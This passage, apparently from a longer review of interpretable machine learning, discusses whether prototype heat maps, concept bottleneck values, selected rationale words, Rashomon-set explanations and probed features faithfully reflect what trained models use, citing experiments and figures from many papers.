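The enlarged grid was barely better than chance for ProtoTree. For ProtoPNet on birds, it was much better than chance and nearly as good as the alternatives, perhaps because the photographs were cropped around the bird, which made the important pixels easy to find.

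A misplaced box can make a sound model look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5% of its highlighted pixels lay on the bird. With the enlarged grids, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of its matches in test photographs counted as background. With PRP, both figures were 0.5%, and only one prototype counted as background. In one example, the enlarged grid seemed to show the network comparing tree branches, but the score also depended on the bird.

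A designer who trusted the boxes might therefore delete useful prototypes or reject a good classifier. The designer could also accept a bad one. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work in which ProtoPNet's boxes hid a model's reliance on an artefact unrelated to the task, such as a watermark.

Better attribution reduced the apparent bias in ProtoPNet but did not remove it. With a VGG-19 backbone, 15.4% of the prototypes seemed to show background in the enlarged grids, and 10.0% still did with PRP. Some of those prototypes may really depend on the background.

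### Dividing the score among all the pixels

Wolf and colleagues replaced the enlarged grids with Shapley values, the rule behind SHAP. Their method, ProtoPFaith, divides the squared distance between the image and a prototype among all the pixels. The shares add up to the difference between the actual distance and the distance for a baseline image. Exact Shapley values would take too many calculations, so the method approximates them. It also drops the logarithm from ProtoPNet's similarity score so that the class scores depend linearly on the distances.

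They tested the method on birds, dogs and chest X-rays. For each prototype, they took the training image that had supplied its vector, removed the pixels that each method ranked most important, and measured how far the distance rose from zero. On all three datasets, the distance rose more than 1,000 times as much when they removed ProtoPFaith's top pixels as when they removed the enlarged grid's. For the birds, the summary scores were 3.72 for ProtoPFaith and 0.00045 for the enlarged grid.

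This seems to conflict with Xu-Darme and colleagues' finding that ProtoPNet's enlarged grids worked fairly well on birds. The studies used different networks and removed pixels in different ways, but the logarithm in the similarity score probably also matters. It makes the score so steep near a perfect match that a tiny increase in distance can remove most of it.

Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted the most important pixels from the photographs that had supplied ProtoPNet's prototypes, and the similarity score fell by more than 80% before they had removed 2% of the image. They infer that the score depends on an area of about that size. But these photographs start with a perfect match, so here too almost any disturbance would greatly reduce the score. Wolf and colleagues conclude instead that a prototype in their networks draws on most of the image, because their Shapley values spread the credit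 widely.

Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that these wider heat maps are more faithful but harder to interpret. In the pneumonia classifier, nearly all of ProtoPNet's boxes for the prototypes lay in the background of the X-ray. The Shapley values highlighted parts of the lungs, which a doctor would find more relevant, but also general anatomy such as the heart and spine.

SmoothGrads, PRP and Shapley values are all post hoc methods. ProtoPNet's designers contrasted their network with such methods, yet its explanations now seem to need one to trace the similarity score back to pixels. The decision is still simpler to explain than an ordinary classifier's, because the post hoc method only has to explain a single similarity score and the head's formula explains the rest, but readers who trust the picture are also relying on the method that produced it.

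### Limiting what each score can depend on

Another solution is to build a backbone in which each patch vector can depend only on a small area of the image. The explanation can then show the entire receptive field, with no need to estimate which pixels mattered.

Carmichael and colleagues did this in PixPNet by taking the patch vectors from earlier layers of standard backbones. A program calculates each vector's exact receptive field, which the explanation displays. To test the heat maps, they started with an image of random pixels and restored the original pixels in order of importance until the similarity score returned to its original value. The table compares their heat maps with enlarged grids for five versions of the VGG backbone.

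| Average receptive field | Accuracy on birds | Pixels restored, PixPNet's heat map | Pixels restored, enlarged grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7% of the image | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| 33.5% | 78.1% | 29.5% | 99.2% |
| 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

Accuracy was 81.8% with another backbone, which had a receptive field of 100%. Accuracy was therefore about six percentage points lower when a small area was shown, though the backbones also differed in other ways. PRP did not do consistently well in this test. With a shortened ResNet-18, it needed 25.4% of the pixels, compared with 96.8% for the enlarged grid, but with a shortened ResNet-50 it needed all of them.

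The guarantee covers only the displayed match. Changing pixels outside the matched patch's receptive field can't alter that patch's score, but it could create a better match elsewhere and so raise the prototype's activation.

*This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to medicine. Its network, Proto-BagNet, checks scans of the retina for drusen, small fatty deposits that can be a sign of eye disease. Each patch vector depends on only 33 by 33 pixels of a 496 by 496 scan, about 0.4% of the area. The network has five prototypes for healthy scans and five for scans with drusen. A prototype's activation is the average score of its five best-matching patches, so an explanation shows at most 50 patches, or about 22% of the scan.

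Djoumessi and colleagues then masked everything except those patches and ran the network again. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen scan with drusen above a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC was 0.9916 before masking and 0.9918 after.

The design nearly guarantees this result. The five best patches for each prototype remain intact, so their scores cannot change, and an activation can rise only if a partly masked patch matches even better. In the test, this rarely made a difference. ProtoPNet's design does not guarantee that an intact patch keeps its score, because masking the surroundings could change its vector.

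Starting from the masked scans, they also covered the displayed patches that matched one prototype at a time, to test whether the patches affected the prediction in the direction that the explanation claimed. Covering patches that matched healthy prototypes raised the predicted probability of drusen in healthy scans by 0.27 on average, and covering patches that matched drusen prototypes lowered it by 0.42 in scans with drusen. The patches therefore had a substantial effect on the decision, in the claimed direction.

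Even with this backbone, ProtoPNet's boxes were misleading because the evidence was scattered across the scan, so a box around the top 5% of the heat map covered almost the whole retina. The improvement required both a small receptive field and a display that matched it.

Accuracy on the 498 test scans was 96.8% (about 16 errors), compared with 99.8% (one error) for ProtoPNet. Drusen are small enough to fit in such patches, but a disease that doctors recognise from the arrangement of structures far apart would be harder to detect this way.

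Even if we know which 33 by 33 pixels produced a score, we don't yet know which of their properties mattered. An ophthalmologist recognised drusen in all five of Proto-BagNet's disease prototypes, and in 40 annotated scans about 84% of the displayed patches contained drusen. This makes it more likely that the network responds to drusen, but it could also be responding to a patch's brightness, contrast or compression artefacts. Shrinking the receptive field would not remove the JPEG cue, because the artefacts appear all over the photograph. Researchers can investigate by changing one property of an image at a time, such as hue, texture or contrast, and measuring the effect on the similarity score. Xu-Darme and colleagues consider this useful but note that some similarities remain unintelligible.

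### Keeping prototypes at right angles

*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer design that addresses duplicate prototypes. Late in training, the usual loss function pushes all the patch vectors of a class towards their average, and the prototypes can follow until several are nearly identical. Wolf and colleagues found such duplicates in their bird and dog networks. An explanation that displays these duplicates repeats one piece of evidence as if it were several.

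Earlier networks added a penalty for similar prototypes, which the rest of the loss could outweigh. Jia and colleagues instead require the prototypes of each class to have length 1 and to be at right angles to one another, so that no two can coincide. If f is a patch vector and uₖ is prototype k, the match between the patch and the class is

E = Σₖ σₖ (uₖ · f)²

Training adjusts the weights σₖ and can set some to exactly zero, which removes prototypes the class does not need. Two further penalties encourage each prototype's scores to concentrate in a few grid cells and discourage different prototypes from highlighting the same cells.

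Requiring prototypes to be at right angles does not, by itself, determine which ones an explanation should show. Suppose f = (3, 4) and both weights are 1. The prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1) contribute 9 and 16, for a total of 25. The prototypes (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) are also at right angles, but they contribute 25 and 0. Both pairs give the same total for every possible patch, so the class score cannot be used to choose between them. The fruit sorter had the same freedom, since it could use either a and b or their sum and difference. Jia and colleagues recognise this problem. Unequal weights reduce it, and the penalties on the grid are meant to favour prototypes that correspond to separate parts of the object.

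These constraints prevent exact duplicates, but they apply to vectors and grid cells rather than to what people see. Two prototypes at right angles could respond to different properties of the same wing, or one could respond to compression artefacts. Because the formula squares each product, a patch vector that points in the opposite direction from a prototype also counts as a strong match, unless the backbone cannot produce such vectors. A heat map concentrated on one grid cell can still mislead if the backbone is deep, because the score in that cell may depend on most of the photograph.

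## Can a feature carry information that its name hides?

A prototype explanation leaves the reader to guess which property of a patch produced a high similarity score. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, seem to remove the guesswork because every feature has a name. The extractor is a set of detectors that each estimate the probability that a named property, or concept, is present in the input. The head predicts the label from these estimates.

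*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model could help a doctor look for melanoma, a skin cancer. The detectors estimate whether a patch of skin has dots or streaks, and the doctor can check whether the streaks are really there and whether the model counts them towards melanoma, as it should. If a detector is wrong, the doctor can correct its value, and the head then recomputes the prediction.

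The head receives only the concept values, so the argument from f(x) = h(φ(x)) applies. But that argument doesn't show that a value named "streaks" carries only information about whether there are streaks. Researchers use the term "leakage" for any other information the value carries.

### Two values that both mean yes

Suppose two bird species both have striped wings, but one has a short beak and the other a long one. The model has a "striped wing" concept but no concept for the beak. Its striped-wing detector outputs 0.6 for every short-beaked bird and 0.9 for every long-beaked one. A reader would take both values to mean that the bird has a striped wing, and the detector is always right if values above 0.5 count as "yes". But a head with a threshold at 0.75 can separate the two species perfectly. The explanation would then be "the long-beaked species, because it has a striped wing", even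 though both species have striped wings.

If the two species are equally common, identifying a bird's species takes one bit of information. The detector's value provides the whole bit, but the true answer to "Does it have a striped wing?" provides none of it, because the answer is always yes.

Ordinary training can favour this leakage. In many concept bottleneck models, the detectors and the head are trained together to minimise a weighted sum of concept errors and label errors. The usual loss for a concept that is present is −ln p, so detector values of 0.6 and 0.9 give losses of 0.51 and 0.11, or 0.31 on average. A detector that gave 0.99 for every bird would have a concept loss of only 0.01, but the head could then do no better than give each species a probability of 0.5, which adds a label loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If both kinds of error have equal weight and the head makes almost no mistakes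 with the leaking detector, the total loss is about 0.31 with leakage and 0.70 without it.

Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a person saw the value of 0.6 for "striped wing" and set it to 1 to confirm that the wing is striped, the prediction would change to the wrong species.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes how two groups demonstrated the problem in 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to show that an accurate concept detector may rely on parts of the input unrelated to its concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that when concept values are graded rather than yes or no, the head can extract information from them about other concepts or the label.

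### When accuracy is too good

One sign of leakage is that a model is more accurate than its concepts alone would allow. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained models to sort pictures of clothing using eight broad concepts, such as "clothes", "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so the concepts can't distinguish them even when every value is correct. A classifier given the true concept values was 60% accurate. A standard concept bottleneck model reached 91.2%, but its accuracy fell to about 60% when the researchers replaced its concept values with the true ones.

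Restricting each class to the concepts that a designer considers relevant to it reduced the problem. Accuracy fell to about 57%, which left no surplus. Leakage is still possible in principle, because low, middling and high values of "tops" could distinguish three garments.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a more extreme example. Many recent models take the output f(x) of a large image network, multiply it by a matrix W_c to get the concept values, and multiply those by a second matrix W_f to get the class scores:

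W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x)

The two multiplications are equivalent to one, so if there are enough concepts, the head can undo the first and behave like an ordinary linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues obtained over 85% accuracy on 100 classes of photographs using random strings of letters as concepts, and again using terms from Roman law. With the Roman law concepts, the recognition of an animal could be explained by the term "jurisprudentes".

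Their remedy is to put a nonlinear layer before the concept values so that the two matrices can't merge. This layer doesn't prevent leakage in general, because a nonlinear detector can also output 0.6 for one species and 0.9 for another.

### Measuring leakage

Surplus accuracy reveals leakage only when the true concepts are poor predictors of the label. Two other measures compare the information in predicted concepts with the information in true ones. If I(A; B) is the information that A gives about B, Y is the label, Cᵢ is the true value of concept i and Ĉᵢ is its predicted value, the comparisons are

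concept-task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)

interconcept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Concept-task leakage is averaged over concepts, and interconcept leakage is averaged over pairs of concepts. In the bird example, the concept-task leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Interconcept leakage would occur if the "striped wing" value also revealed more about the predicted tail colour than real stripes reveal about the real tail colour.

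Skirzyński and colleagues measured both on pictures of cartoon robots. A rule based on body parts determines whether each robot is a "Glorp" or a "Drent", so the researchers know exactly which concepts matter. They compared a standard model with three variants. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number, and a probabilistic model (ProbCBM) represents it by a probability distribution. An energy-based model (ECBM) learns to detect concepts and predict labels from a shared encoding of the image.

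| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Standard | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These figures come from one training run per model, so small differences between them mean little. The energy-based model scores near zero because, until someone intervenes, it predicts the label directly from the image encoding without using its concepts. Its concept values carry almost no extra information, but an explanation that cited them would still cite values the model didn't use in its decision.

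A high score does not prove that the head uses the leaked information either. Some of the test robots had foot types absent from training, so the correct answer to all six foot concepts was "no". A probe could still tell whether the feet were pointy or flat from the concept embedding model's numbers for those six concepts, with at least 99% accuracy. But in three of four training runs, the difference between pointy and flat feet affected the model's label score much less than it did for familiar feet.

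To find out whether a model uses leaked information, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the detector values passed to the head with the yes-or-no answers they already implied. A value of 0.6, for example, became "yes". This cannot correct a mistake or introduce one, so any loss of accuracy must come from removing other information that the values carried.

With true concept labels in training, the standard model's accuracy did not change. Its values had shown some leakage, but the head evidently did not depend on it. The results differed when the image-text model CLIP supplied the concept labels, a common way to avoid paying people to annotate images. On the robots that received an intervention, the model's own answers lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the true answers lowered it by 14.7. With concepts written by a language model, both kinds of answer lowered it by 7.8 points.

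The test may slightly exaggerate the role of leaked information. In these automatically labelled models, a correction to "yes" or "no" sets a concept to a value near the top or bottom of the detector's usual range, and the head may rarely have received so many extreme values together. The effect can still be serious. On photographs of 25 bird species, correcting every concept reduced the accuracy of a CLIP-based model from 84.8% to 44.5%, but raised the accuracy of a model trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%.

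### Should designers remove leakage?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute the hidden information to the training objective, which rewards each value for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, a value could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the objective.

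One experiment used computer-generated scenes in which a network had to name an object's shape. The scene's orientation was not one of the concepts and did not affect the answer. Even so, the network's concept values removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation that remained once the true concepts were known. An ordinary network's internal numbers removed 42.7%.

Their remedy penalizes the distance between each value and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the bird example, this would pull the values for both species towards the same number. The table shows the effect of their strongest penalty. "Leakage" is the fraction by which the concept values reduce uncertainty about certain relevant but unlisted properties.

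| Images | Leakage, standard | Leakage, penalised | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated scenes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB-200 birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty removed the measured leakage in the simple scenes, but much of it remained in photographs. Almudévar and colleagues see the lower accuracy as a sign that the standard model's predictions had relied on information outside the concepts, rather than as a defect.

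Their measure can also miss the leakage that matters most. With the mildest penalty, measured leakage in the generated scenes fell to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%. Models that passed only yes-or-no answers to the head scored about 30%, so the mildly penalised values must still have revealed the object's shape. The measure missed this because it covered only floor and wall colours.

Espinosa Zarlenga draws the opposite conclusion from the same trade-off. Lists of concepts are rarely complete, so a model with no leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. With 22 of the 112 bird attributes in a standard version of CUB-200, a model designed to avoid leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while a hybrid model whose head also received 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3%.

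The hybrid's training included an extra loss that measures the label errors remaining after every named concept is set to its true value. This taught the head to respond sensibly to corrections. The hybrid detected the named concepts almost as well as the other model and gained more from interventions. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the hybrid's five largest weights were on concepts that also ranked in the non-leaking model's top five. The same overlap was 4.5 between two training runs of the non-leaking model, and 2.0 when the hybrid was trained without the extra loss.

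Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone should call one of these models interpretable and not the other. One answer is that two models can have similar top weights and still make decisions on different grounds. The additional 26 percentage points of accuracy had to come largely from the unnamed numbers, so a list of named concepts would often omit what determined the predicted species.

The hybrid at least keeps the unnamed information separate, so an explanation can report how much the 22 concepts and the 500 other numbers each contributed. This is impossible for the "striped wing" value because it combines the stripes and the beak in one number. Madsen and colleagues require a similar report for the part of a language model's score that no concept accounts for. Kalampalikis and colleagues use a similar side-channel for unnamed information, estimate its share of the model's predictive power, and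 can switch it off.

The two positions are therefore closer than the papers' titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, adding an unnamed variable to hold the missing information so that the named ones can stay pure. The two sides still disagree, mostly about evidence. Almudévar and colleagues measure what the concept values contain, while Espinosa Zarlenga judges models by their accuracy, weights and response to corrections, and considers broader claims about lost interpretability unfalsifiable until someone defines interpretability.

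### When a correction makes the prediction worse

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the unnamed part of the representation contains all the information about the label that is in the input but missing from the concepts. The second, localisation, is that the information about each named concept is in the part that an intervention changes. These conditions were meant to describe models that are both accurate and open to correction.

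In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that replacing a wrong concept value with the right one can increase the error by any amount. This is true even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

Correcting a feature can make a classifier's prediction wrong. Suppose the wing detector gives the wrong answer whenever a bird is in the shade, and an unnamed number records the shade. The head can learn to reverse the detector's answer for shaded birds to predict the right species. If a person corrects the detector's answer, the head reverses the corrected answer and predicts the wrong species. The explanation was misleading even before the correction, because for shaded birds the head treated "no striped wing" as evidence of a striped wing.

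Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on CUB-200 with 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. In models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved predictions on average. But in 91.2% of the sequences, predictions were worse at some intermediate step than before any correction. This matters because a doctor or birdwatcher is unlikely to check all 50 concepts.

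They then added a penalty for any increase in the label loss when one more concept is corrected. The share of sequences with a harmful step, counting even tiny increases, fell to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. The new penalty reduced the average largest increase in a sequence from 0.0054 to 0.0004. For comparison, correcting every concept in models trained without either loss raised the label loss by 0.0198. Harm was more common when the concepts left more of the label unexplained, which supports the view that incomplete concept lists cause much of it.

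### When the choice of words gives away the label

Features can also be pieces of the input. Some text classifiers split the work between two networks, as INSHAPE does for time series. A selector picks a few words, which serve as the explanation, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Lei and colleagues introduced this design in 2016 and trained both networks together, which is difficult because gradient descent works by small adjustments and each word is either selected or not.

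Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid joint training with a method called FRESH:

1. A support model learns to classify complete texts, and a scoring method such as attention weights or gradients rates the importance of each word.
2. An extractor keeps the words with the highest scores, or the unbroken span with the highest total. In their experiments it kept between 10% and 30% of the text.
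3. A separate classifier learns from these snippets and never receives anything else.

They call the snippets faithful by construction because the classifier has no other text to use. This claim is correct, but it covers only the final classifier, so the importance scores need not be faithful to the support model. The explanation is incomplete for the whole system because the support model processes the full text before the extractor chooses a snippet, and that choice can itself signal the label.

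Suppose a selector and a predictor are trained together to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and every review contains both commas and full stops. The selector picks a comma from every positive review and a full stop from every negative one. The predictor sees only the selected mark, but it learns which label goes with each mark, and the pair classifies every review correctly. Commas are just as common in negative reviews, so the useful information comes from the selector's choice of mark.

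Jethani and colleagues, in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), prove that such codes can be very short. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, selecting at most one feature per input is enough to encode the label. In a 100-word text, for example, the position of a single selected word can signal any of 100 classes. Designers usually penalise long selections to keep explanations short, but this makes the problem worse because it favours a one-feature code over a selection of several relevant words.

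They also found that selectors can omit features that determine which other features matter. Suppose the first box on a form determines which of two later boxes counts. The selector can use the first box to choose the relevant later box, then pass on only that one. The predictor gives the right answer, but the explanation leaves out the first box.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a selector that classifies a text as negative because it contains the word "Iran", but passes on only the word "disappointed" to the predictor, which then also classifies the text as negative. The predictor can rely on "disappointed" even if the word is a poor guide in general, because the selector picks it only after classifying the text as negative. A lone comma would make readers suspicious, but they would find this explanation plausible, and it would hide a prejudice.

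*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) argues that selected words are only as interpretable as the selector, because a designer could train a selector to imitate any opaque classifier and encode its answer in the choice of words passed to the predictor. The paper compares the selected words to the unnamed numbers that enter the last layer of an ordinary network.

FRESH is less prone to deliberate-looking codes of this kind. Its extractor is not rewarded for helping the final classifier, so training does not push the two towards a shared code of commas and full stops. A milder problem remains. Suppose a review praises the acting and criticises the plot, and the support model classifies it as negative overall. Its importance scores may then be highest for the criticism, in which case the final classifier receives only "a dull plot" and predicts "negative". The snippet shows everything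 that the final classifier used, but it omits the praise, which the support model had already weighed against the criticism.

One remedy is to examine the words the selector leaves out. Jain and colleagues report that Yu and colleagues argued in 2019 that a selection should contain all the relevant information, and added a third network that competes with the others during training. A comma alone fails this requirement because the rest of the review still reveals the reviewer's opinion. But a selector could meet it by passing on every word of opinion along with the comma.

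Jacovi and Goldberg call selections that encode the label "Trojan explanations". Their remedy, as *This Reads Like That* (2023) describes it, is to have a model classify the full text first and then expand the selection until the selected words alone produce the same answer. Training on full reviews would not particularly lead a classifier to label a comma positive, so a comma alone would be unlikely to produce that label. The drawback is that the designer can no longer say that the model received only the selected words.

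### Changing what the explanation leaves out

The concept values and the selected words have the same weakness. In both cases, the head receives only the features shown to the reader, but the extractor processes the whole input and can encode more in a feature than its name conveys. FRESH helps by removing the reward for encoding this extra information, but its choice of snippet still depends on the full text.

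We can test for this kind of hidden information by leaving the cited property alone and changing something else. Lengthening the bird's beak in the photograph without touching its striped wing would raise the "striped wing" value from 0.6 to 0.9. Replacing "dull" with "gripping" in the review without touching the punctuation would make the selector pick a comma instead of a full stop. The label would change in both cases.

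## Are the features that separate the classes the ones a model uses?

In a concept bottleneck model or a shapelet classifier, the head receives a known list of features, so a person at least knows which values can affect the decision. Many explanations cite features that aren't on such a list. Someone notices that a property separates the classes in the data, or recovers it from the values inside a network, and concludes that the network uses it. The two fruit sorters show that this conclusion doesn't follow, but they are artificial, so we need experiments to find out how often it is wrong for trained models.

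### Equally accurate models, different features

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman coined the term "Rashomon effect" for cases in which several models describe a dataset equally well (*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, 2025). The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. A Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose error is close to the lowest found.

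Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed reporting the range of a feature's importance across such a set. Suppose we shuffle the colour values among the 1,000 fruit, so that about half get the wrong colour. A head that uses only colour then misclassifies about half the fruit, and a head that uses only length misclassifies none. A head that opens the lemon chute for anything yellow or long misclassifies about a quarter, because only the limes that became yellow go down the wrong chute. All three heads were perfect before the shuffling, so the data are compatible with a reliance on colour, measured as the increase in error, of anywhere from 0 to 50 percentage points.

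The range also depends on which kinds of model the set includes. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compared a set of decision trees with a set that mixed boosted trees, neural networks and other models. Most of the decision trees gave one feature an importance near 0 or near 1, while many models in the mixed set gave it an importance between 0.25 and 0.6. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) takes it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity differ in which genes matter.

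### Do models with different explanations behave differently?

If two accurate models have different explanations, the models may use different features, or the explanation method may have produced the difference. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) tries to distinguish these cases using metamorphic testing, a way to test software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester checks whether related inputs give outputs that are related in the expected way.

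Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models from six families on each of two datasets, Californian house prices and wine quality. They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for house prices, all boosted trees, and 27 for wine quality, all tree-based. They explained each model's predictions for 50 test cases with SHAP and LIME, shifted individual features by a fixed amount, and checked whether five relations held. The table shows how often each relation failed.

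| Relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than shifting the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models have the same top feature, shifting it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few pairs |
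| Shifting a feature with a score near zero barely affects the prediction or the explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Shifts of the top two features move the prediction in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The third relation is the most direct test of what a model uses, and its failure rates are about what chance would produce. If the explanations were unrelated to the models' sensitivities, each of the two models would pass its half of the test about half the time, so both would pass about a quarter of the time, a failure rate of about 75%. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations in a Rashomon set are often artefacts of the explanation method.

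The evidence for this is thin, because two models rarely had different top features. With SHAP, the top features differed in 10% of comparisons for houses and 12% for wine. With LIME, they differed in 3% and under 1%, respectively. LIME gave all 27 wine models the same top feature, either because one feature dominates every model or because LIME hides differences between them. The surviving models were also of very similar kinds, so they may have differed little.

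The relation can also fail when both explanations are right. Suppose one model's price estimate moves by 3 when income shifts and by 2 when the age of the house shifts, while a second model's estimate moves by 0.5 and 1 for the same shifts. Income is the first model's top feature and age is the second's, but the relation fails because the first model is more sensitive to age than the second is.

SHAP also doesn't measure how sensitive a prediction is to a shift in a feature. In a linear model, for example, a feature at its average value scores 0 however large its weight, even though shifting it would change the prediction. Some failures of the other relations may therefore come from this mismatch rather than from errors in SHAP.

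### Recovering a value and changing it

Studying features inside a network requires different tools. One is the probe, usually a weighted sum of the network's activations, the numbers it computes at some layer. The probe's accuracy on new inputs measures how well it can recover a property from those activations. This accuracy doesn't settle whether the network uses the property, because a network can leave a recoverable property unused, as the fruit sorters showed, or use one that the probe recovers poorly.

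*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) describes a network whose only activation is M², where M follows a bell curve centred on zero. M and −M give the same activation, so no probe can predict M better than always guessing 0. But a classifier that tested whether M² was greater than 1 would use M, since changing M from 0 to 2 would change its answer.

An activation intervention tests for use by changing the activations while the network runs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the most common form, which copies activations from one run into another. To find where a language model represents the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher can:

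1. run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations;
2. run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the activations of one component with the saved ones;
3. check whether the model's answer has moved from Rome towards Paris.

The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so any effect must come from how the model handles that difference. The result holds only for the kinds of prompt the researcher compares.

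### Counting objects in an image

Huang and Chang used both tools on a vision transformer they had trained to count squares and rectangles. The model counted them without error. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. The tokens exchange information at every layer. An additional token, called CLS, collects information about the whole image, and in the standard design the head receives only this token.

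Researchers compared an image of two objects with a copy from which one object was missing. In the middle layers, they copied the shared object's token from the two-object run into the one-object run. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2, even though that patch of the image was identical in both. A probe recovered the count only weakly from such tokens. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens across had no effect.

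The CLS token showed a similar gap. Probes reached about 90% accuracy on it in the middle layers, but replacing the token changed the model's answer only in the final layers. The same patterns held across 20 pairs of images.

The network's design explains part of the result, because an object token can't affect the head after the last exchange between tokens, whatever information it contains. The middle-layer result is more surprising, but the probe also had a harder task than the intervention. The probe had to identify the exact count, from one to ten, using a single token, while the intervention needed only enough information to change the answer from 1 to 2. In another test, Huang and Chang copied an object's token from a three-object image into a one-object image. The answer rose to 2 but never to 3, which suggests that the token carried only rough information about the count.

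### A pendulum's energy

In *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026), a network learned to predict a pendulum's next state from its current one. A probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the network's activations almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that the probe accounts for) of 1.00.

Liao and Cao then tested whether the network used the energy. The probe's weights define a direction u in the space of activations. For a state s and a second state s′, called the donor, they replaced only the part of the activations that lies along u:

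h′ = h(s) + u (u · h(s′) − u · h(s))

They ran the rest of the network on h′. The correlation between the resulting change in its output and the difference in energy between the two states was −0.01. The network did not need the energy, because the pendulum's angle and velocity already determine its next state.

Next, they trained a new head to predict the pendulum's turning point, the widest angle of its swing, from the same activations. The turning point depends directly on the energy, and this time the correlation was 0.97. They describe the energy as becoming "load-bearing" when the training objective changes, but the original network did not change. They had given one extractor two heads, as with the fruit sorters, and only the head that needed the energy used it. The result shows that a probe can score perfectly whether or not a head uses the feature, but it doesn't show what the original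 network would do if someone retrained it.

In another of their systems, a simulated wave, the training objective did affect what the network represented. A probe recovered energy with an R² of 0.13 from a network trained to predict the next state, compared with 0.99 from one trained on energy.

A correlation could also be near zero because an effect raises the prediction in some states and lowers it in others. That is less likely here, because Liao and Cao report that replacing the energy changed the pendulum network's predictions no more than a similar change in a random direction did. They found the same pattern in a fluid-flow model with 158 million parameters, trained by other researchers. There, the R² for kinetic energy was 0.92, and the correlation was 0.06 for the model's own prediction and 0.85 for a new head.

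They also show why the difference matters in practice. Twelve models had learned a task with a misleading shortcut, and a probe recovered the relevant quantity from all of them with an R² of 1.00. On data where the shortcut no longer worked, six models had an accuracy of 0.14, while models that used the quantity reached 1.00. The intervention separated the two groups in advance, and its results correlated with accuracy at 0.97. Because the groups were so distinct, this correlation is only weak evidence of how well the intervention would rank more similar models.

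### Sparse autoencoder features

A single number inside a network may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for a clearer set of features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations h as a sum of directions,

h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

with only a few of the amounts fᵢ above zero for any one input. Each direction dᵢ is a feature, and people usually name it after the inputs that activate it most strongly. Such a name describes a correlation, just as "yellow" describes what lemons have in common. The list of features isn't unique either. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that autoencoders trained separately on the same network can find different features, even when those features together cover the same part of the space. The brightness sorter allowed the same choice between a and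 b and their sum and difference.

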